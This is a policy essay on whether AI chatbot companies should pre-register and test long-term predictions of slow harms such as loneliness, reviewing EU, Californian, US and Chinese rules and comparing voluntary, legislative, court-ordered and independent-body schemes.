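Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it won't apply until those rules do.

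This delay is one reason for caution about a finding in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). The paper coded 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 and reported that 77.1 per cent showed no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Many of the incidents happened before the Act existed, and it would not have covered all of them. The paper also relied on keyword searches of incident reports, and journalists have little reason to mention a company's monitoring plan. It reported compliance in 87.5 per cent of the 24 incidents that companies had detected themselves, against 5.3 per cent of the rest. But it judged compliance partly by how an incident was detected, so some of this gap was built into the method.

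The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to a person's health and breaches of fundamental rights (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report most such incidents, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 separately requires reporting from companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", which in practice includes the leading chatbot companies. That duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach it.

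A slow harm would rarely trigger these duties. The deadlines in Article 73 start when the provider finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The hypothetical chatbot causes only 9 per cent of the depression cases among its users, so the company could examine all 5.5 million cases one by one and find none to report. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem how to count an incident when one model's harm is spread across many people.

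Companies can show they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code treats serious harm to mental health as a reportable incident, and its Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither the Code nor Article 72 specifies how a company should analyse the data it collects.

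The Code requires companies to estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, and roughly when they expect to have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than their existing ones. The risks they must always consider include large-scale manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company must publish a summary of its assessments only if this is necessary to deal with the risks. The authorities have therefore accepted that an AI company can put dates on uncertain events, but they have asked for dates only for what models will be able to do, not for what will happen to users.

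### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks from their services every year and before releasing a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments must cover any actual or foreseeable serious harm to people's mental well-being. Outside auditors check the companies' compliance, and the companies then publish the assessments and audits but may remove confidential information.

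This comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring a public prediction about users. But a company doesn't have to give a number, so it can describe loneliness as a low risk after mitigation and never be proved wrong. The assessments also don't need a comparison group. However, since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from these companies to study the risks. They could use it to compare users before and after a product change, which is difficult with public data alone.

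Whether the duties cover ChatGPT depends on how the Commission classifies it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT, and whether a designation should cover only search or the whole chatbot.

The EU's Digital Services Act is easier to apply to a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its chatbot, Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The investigation covered, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. The harm in this case was fast and visible, but the same duty to assess risks in advance would apply to a feature that might make users dependent.

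### Two California laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

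From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and a state office will publish the data. This will be the first regular public measurement of its kind that a law requires of chatbot companies, but the number of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. If a company reports 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next, but its users doubled over the same period, the rate per user fell by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues propose separating the change in the number of users from the change in the rate per user. They would class this case as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each is at less risk. That classification could be wrong if the company's detector had started to miss more people in distress.

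SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks. All developers covered by the law must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As Sidhu and colleagues describe, these incidents include injuries after someone steals a model or developers lose control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Half a million extra cases of depression would not qualify, because no single incident would have caused them.

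Mengesha and colleagues state that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California (through SB 53) and New York (from 2027) had made reporting of AI incidents mandatory. Their list may be incomplete, because since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which are AI incidents on any ordinary definition. Those reports are public, and they are useful partly because a crash is easy to recognise and date.

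### An American inquiry and China's rules

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after release. If a company has a private forecast of long-term effects on teenagers, this inquiry is one of the few ways an official might see it. The public may have to wait years for a report, since the agency's similar inquiry into social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced one in September 2024.

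China has gone further and regulates emotional dependence directly. Its rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction took effect in July 2026. A draft published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, interrupt anyone who had used the service continuously for two hours, and have a person take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would also have had to submit a safety assessment to the authorities, including how long people use them.

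To assess dependence, a provider has to choose a way to measure it, so the Chinese approach could produce a lot of data on slow harms. But under the draft, the assessments would go to the authorities, with no duty to publish them. The draft also set the two-hour limit without requiring anyone to check whether interruptions reduce dependence over a year.

None of these measures requires a comparison group, so a company could comply with all of them without learning whether its product makes people lonelier.

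| Measure | Prediction about users? | Long horizon? | Publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | No | Yes, the system's lifetime | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 (incidents) | No | No | No |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Only as part of systemic risks | Yes, continued monitoring | Summaries, where necessary |
| Digital Services Act | Foreseeable risks, without numbers | Reviewed every year | Yes, with confidential parts removed |
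| California SB 243 | No | Annual counts from 2027 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Only for catastrophic risks | No | Plans and model reports, but not individual incidents |
| FTC inquiry | No, but it may uncover private ones | No | If the agency chooses |
| China's rules, as drafted | No | No fixed period | No |

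## Should registration be required, and who should run it?

Any AI company could already register a long-term prediction without a new law, but none appears to have done so. Rather than wait for volunteers, a legislature could require registration from companies above a certain size, a court could impose it on a company that has lost or settled a lawsuit, or an independent body could measure the effects itself with access to companies' data.

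### Leaving it to the companies

Under a voluntary scheme, a company would file its prediction in a public registry, ask a university to analyse the results, and publish them on the promised date. OpenAI and Google already do some of this for experiments lasting a few weeks. The scheme could start with a single product, which would at least show whether a year-long prediction is workable.

If registration is voluntary, a company with private doubts about its chatbot has good reason not to register. Lubin and Gilbert believe that product managers could build health measures into their work without a regulator. But they note that many people who tried to put other concerns ahead of growth at companies like Google and Facebook later left, not always by choice.

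### A legal duty that grows with the product

Lubin and Gilbert's proposal, written mainly with social media in mind, is also the most detailed model for a legal duty. Large platforms already run randomised experiments on most changes to see whether people click more or stay longer. Lubin and Gilbert would add questions about users' health to those experiments. They suggest measuring depression with a standard two-question survey and social trust with the old polling question of whether most people can be trusted.

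The test would depend on the kind of change. A company usually releases a completely new feature to a small group first, so it can survey that group and compare it with people who are still waiting. Small changes have effects too slight to test one at a time, but many product teams already keep a holdout group of users who get none of them, and could survey that group every quarter. A company whose teams don't keep holdouts could keep one for the whole product. If the other users did worse than the holdout, the company would go back to the last version it had tested.

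The duties would increase with the number of users:

| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring possible harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on them consistently |
| 50 million | Assess the whole product every quarter, with separate results for key groups |
| 100 million | Assess it every month, and test major releases separately |

The first step is close to registration, although the plan does not have to include a forecast. The last step works poorly for slow harms. A harm that takes a year to develop will not show up in a month. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a harmless product has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Requiring one long study would be better than requiring twelve short ones.

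Counting users also misses small products that people use intensely. A companion app with 500,000 users who each spend two hours a day on it takes up as much of people's time as a search tool that ten million people use for six minutes a day, but the app would have no duties under this scheme. A threshold based on total hours of use would treat the two alike, and a lower threshold could apply to products for children.

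Lubin and Gilbert would have a body of experts choose the measures. The rules would specify how large an effect triggers action, and what happens if the company does not fix the problem. People from universities or non-profits with no financial interest in the result would analyse the data.

In the United States, such a law could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which limits what the government can force a company to say. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A survey result fits that description much better than a forecast, which is an opinion about the future. An American law might therefore be legally safer if it required the plan, the study and the result but left the forecast optional. If a company declined to make a forecast,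 the registry could publish forecasts by outsiders.

### A court-ordered scheme

A company that settles a lawsuit can agree to terms that a legislature could not impose on it. When cigarette makers settled with 46 American states, they accepted limits on marketing similar to ones that courts had struck down in state laws. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme that a judge could adapt for social media companies in the same way.

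Half of the scheme would run inside the company. The company would keep a holdout, a group of users who receive no product updates for probably six or twelve months, except for changes that would be unethical to withhold. It would also measure harm in its ordinary experiments. Court-appointed researchers would see the results and the targets managers had set for each product team. If a team's target was more time on the app, the researchers could check what the company did when an experiment raised both time on the app and harm.

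In the other half, the researchers would run their own surveys of users for several years, including users of rival products. They would recruit extra people from groups at higher risk and from the heaviest 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent of users. Some questions would be the same as in the company's surveys, so the researchers could notice if the company's figures looked too good. They could inspect individual records to audit the company's work, but the records would stay on the company's computers. Money from the settlement would pay for all this.

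The design is weak at detecting slow harms. The half with a random comparison group mainly measures things that change quickly, such as bad experiences on the platform and lost sleep. Depression and general well-being are left mainly to the outside survey, which has no such group. Lubin and colleagues suggest a remedy in a footnote. If enough people in the outside survey also belonged to the company's holdout, the researchers could compare them with the other respondents on any outcome they chose. The paper treats this as optional, but it would be the most valuable part of the scheme for measuring a chatbot's effect on loneliness. The scheme also doesn't include forecasts, though a judge could easily add them.

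Lubin and colleagues are open about the risks of making health policy in court. The parties negotiate with less public and expert involvement than a legislature would have. Critics blame a settlement with opioid distributors for making it harder to get medicines that treat opioid addiction. (An attorney general had retained Lubin and two of his colleagues as experts in social media litigation, so they have some stake in the subject.)

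A case in New Mexico shows what a judge may order. In August 2026, after a jury had found against Meta, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the company's platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and restricted their use of AI chatbots. Meta must also report twice a year on its compliance (Education Week, 2026), but it could comply fully without teenagers becoming any happier.

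The limit applies only in New Mexico, so researchers could measure its effects fairly cheaply by surveying teenagers there and in neighbouring states before it begins and again a year later. They would have time to register a prediction, since the order sets Meta no deadline and the company has said it will appeal.

A court can bind only the companies in the case before it. In the ruling, Biedscheid noted that ordering age checks for Meta and not its competitors would be "inequitable and unduly injurious". Courts also act late, and the 29 states that settled with Meta in August 2026 had filed their case in 2023. AI companies could eventually face similar orders. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google and Character.AI are defending multiple lawsuits over harm to chatbot users.

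### An independent body

In the fourth arrangement, the company would do only what nobody else can: create a random holdout and supply coded usage records. An independent body would choose the main outcomes, survey both groups, analyse the answers and publish the results. The company would still register its own prediction, because the prediction is meant to test what the company knows.

The body would need the power to require a holdout as well as access to data. Lubin and Gilbert's *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (2023) compares data access alone to giving researchers the outcomes of a drug trial without telling them who took the placebo. Under the EU's rules on data access, researchers may learn that heavy users of a platform are lonelier, but they can't make the platform withhold a feature from anyone.

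Evidence also suggests that companies' own accounts need checking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from American lawsuits with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok published under EU law. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public claims about safety and the data they held.

A levy on companies could pay for the work. Five cents per user per year would raise $50 million annually from companies with a billion users between them. The body should be independent of ministers as well as companies, because a government with access to records of what people tell their chatbots would itself be a danger.

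The same body could receive reports of harms that nobody had predicted. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that California make such reporting mandatory for AI developers and voluntary for users. They would start with a narrow list of harms, so that officials don't miss serious reports among trivial ones, and widen it as officials learn more. Officials would pass each report to the agency that already has authority over that kind of harm. The system would be cheaper for companies than many other rules, since they would report only when something went wrong, but investigating the reports would take staff. The US government expects its similar reporting system for cyberattacks to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

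Bommasani and colleagues say that reporting complements randomised trials and large studies rather than replaces them. They would consider exempting developers from mandatory reporting who had tested enough before release and published a summary. That would be a mistake for slow harms, because tests before release are least informative about effects that take a year to appear.

### Will companies stop looking?

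Companies have good reason to fear that their forecasts will be used against them in court. The New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties after finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that thousands more cases against social media companies are pending. A cautious company might conclude that it is safer not to know what harm its products might do. Facebook tightened control over its research teams after Frances Haugen leaked its internal research in 2021.

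Economic theory supports this worry. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) shows that companies investigate their products more when they may keep the results private. Suppose a study costs $1 million and is equally likely to produce good news, which would bring in $5 million of extra sales, or bad news, which would cost the company $10 million if it became public. A company that may stay silent expects to gain $1.5 million (0.5 × 5 − 1), so it runs the study. A company that must publish expects to lose $3.5 million (0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1), so it does not.

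A duty to publish could therefore leave the public knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect when companies are liable only for negligence, but not under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful.

This is a good argument against a law that requires only publication. But the proposal also requires a study, so a company could not avoid bad news by not doing one. If the duty covered every large company, none would lose customers to a rival that had skipped the study. The argument is much stronger against voluntary registration, which lets companies choose not to do the study.

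Withholding evidence of harm also carries legal risk. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that the company had restricted the findings of a large study of harmful experiences among young Instagram users, according to Dinzeo's *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (2026). A jury is likely to think worse of a hidden study than of a published one. Publishing a forecast of harm also gives users some warning, which may help a company accused of failing to warn them.

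Legal protection could reduce the remaining risk. Bommasani and colleagues point to aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. Pilots therefore have a reason to report near misses that nobody else would have noticed.

The comparison with aviation is limited because that scheme protects individuals from their regulator and does not cover accidents or crimes. If a study finds that a chatbot has made people depressed, that is an injury, not a near miss. Making the finding confidential would hide it from the people who were hurt, and barring it from court would leave them without their best evidence.

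It would be better to give companies legal protection for the forecast but not for the result. US securities law has protected financial forecasts in a similar way since 1995. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast that turns out to be wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. An AI company could have the same protection if it completed the study on time and had not hidden data that contradicted its forecast. It would remain liable for what it did after the results came in.

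### What would it cost?

Take two companies that each want to test a memory feature for a year. The large one has 100 million users and follows the invented registration, which needs 50,000 people in each group to finish. The small one has 20,000 users, so it enrols all of them and puts half in the holdout. Assume that 37 per cent of people stay to the end, as in the survey of Character.AI users, that each completed survey costs $10, and that design, ethical review and outside analysis cost $500,000. (The last two figures are invented.)

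| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 270,000 | 20,000 |
| People who finish | 100,000 | 7,400 |
| Share of users without the feature | 0.14% | 50% |
| Payments for two surveys | $3.7 million | $274,000 |
| Total cost | $4.2 million | $774,000 |
| Cost per user | 4 cents | $39 |
| Smallest effect it can reliably detect | 0.018 SD | 0.065 SD |

Neither total includes the revenue a company might lose by withholding the feature. If the large company expects an effect of no more than 0.02 SD, it could need only about 13,700 finishers per group, which would cut survey payments to about $1 million.

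The study is close to pointless for the small company, and a law should not require it. Even if memory had no effect, the company would have only about a 39 per cent chance of confirming that, after spending $39 per user and withholding the feature from half its customers.

Four companies of this size could pool their users and have just enough people who finish the study. But a pooled study can hide one bad product. If one of the four raised loneliness by 0.12 SD and the others had no effect, the average would be 0.03 SD, and the 90 per cent interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.05, just inside the margin. Small companies whose products carry unusual risks, such as companions for teenagers, should therefore have some other duty. They could report serious harms and let an independent body recruit their users for a levy-funded study.

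### What if the results come too late?

A year is a long time to wait for a study's results for a parent who thinks a chatbot is harming her child. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how people with urgent problems feel dismissed when experts keep asking them to wait for more evidence. The company may also have replaced the product by the time the study ends.

According to the University of Cambridge, scientists and designers often have to show that a technology causes harm before anyone will let them test a remedy. The psychologist Amy Orben and her co-author Nathan Matias suggest acting sooner, by testing remedies while still gathering evidence of harm. Panels of experts, the public or the communities affected would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy. They would require less if the company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety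 tests.

If a registered study showed loneliness rising after three months but the result was still uncertain, a panel could have the company give a random group of users a version of memory that forgets personal details after 30 days, while the main study continued. If the early result turned out to be a fluke, some users would have had a more forgetful chatbot for a few months. Withdrawing the product on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

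This makes a remedy available sooner, but under any arrangement, parents still can't know today how ten years with an AI tutor will affect an eight-year-old.

### Whose idea of a good life?

If a regulator requires every chatbot company to measure loneliness, it has decided that loneliness matters more than, say, solitude, wit or religious faith. Lubin and Gilbert try to avoid this problem by starting with mental health and trust in other people, which they call apolitical. They think nobody could credibly object to protecting either.

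Lubin and Gilbert's own evidence shows that a regulator that judged videos only by their effect on trust could count a worthwhile video as harmful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one of them worked on experiments with videos urging people to follow health advice. Some of the most persuasive showed nurses describing how people who ignored the rules had made emergency rooms worse, but these videos also reduced viewers' trust in other people. Lubin and Gilbert think the videos probably did more good than harm, and many people would agree.

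A law can require a company to measure an outcome without requiring the outcome to improve. The company could add other outcomes, such as how much users learn or whether they are glad to have the product, and the registry would show them all. A user who values an interesting conversation above a busy social life could read the results and keep using the chatbot. This case for required measurement becomes weaker once a bad score triggers a fine or forces the company to switch off a feature, because then the regulator's priorities override the user's.

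Adults can judge whether a chatbot is pleasant or useful today, but slow effects are much harder to notice. The Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot did not realise it, and METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Adults who want to judge products for themselves should therefore welcome better information. The objection that adults can judge for themselves is stronger against time limits and bans on adults' use, which registration does not require. It also doesn't apply to people who never chose the product, such as a friend the user no longer calls.

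### Which arrangement answers which objection?

| Objection | Voluntary | Legal duty | Court order | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will stop looking | No | Yes, if it requires the study | Only for companies in the case | Yes, if it can require a holdout |
| Small firms cannot pay | Yes, they can stay out | Yes, with a threshold | Depends on who is sued | Yes, with a levy |
| Results come too late | No | Partly, with early surveys | No | Partly, with early surveys |
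| Official outcomes impose one view | The company's view prevails | No | No | No |
| Adults can judge for themselves | Yes | Yes, if it only informs them | Depends on the order | Yes, if it only informs them |
| Outsiders would do it better | No | Only if outsiders analyse the data | Mostly | Yes |

The law should probably require large companies to register their predictions and have an independent body measure the results. A legal requirement would prevent companies from choosing not to find out what their products do, and independent measurement would address the reasonable complaint that a company should not evaluate itself. Outsiders working alone could not measure the effects as well, since only the company can easily create a random holdout group. Voluntary registration is worth trying in the meantime, because a legislature would write a better law after seeing a few real predictions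 succeed or fail.

None of the four fully answers the objections about delay and the good life. Early surveys help with harms that build up over months, but not with those that take a whole childhood to appear. Somebody also has to choose the outcomes. An expert panel can do this more openly than a company would, and revise them when people object, but some users will always be judged by a standard they do not share.
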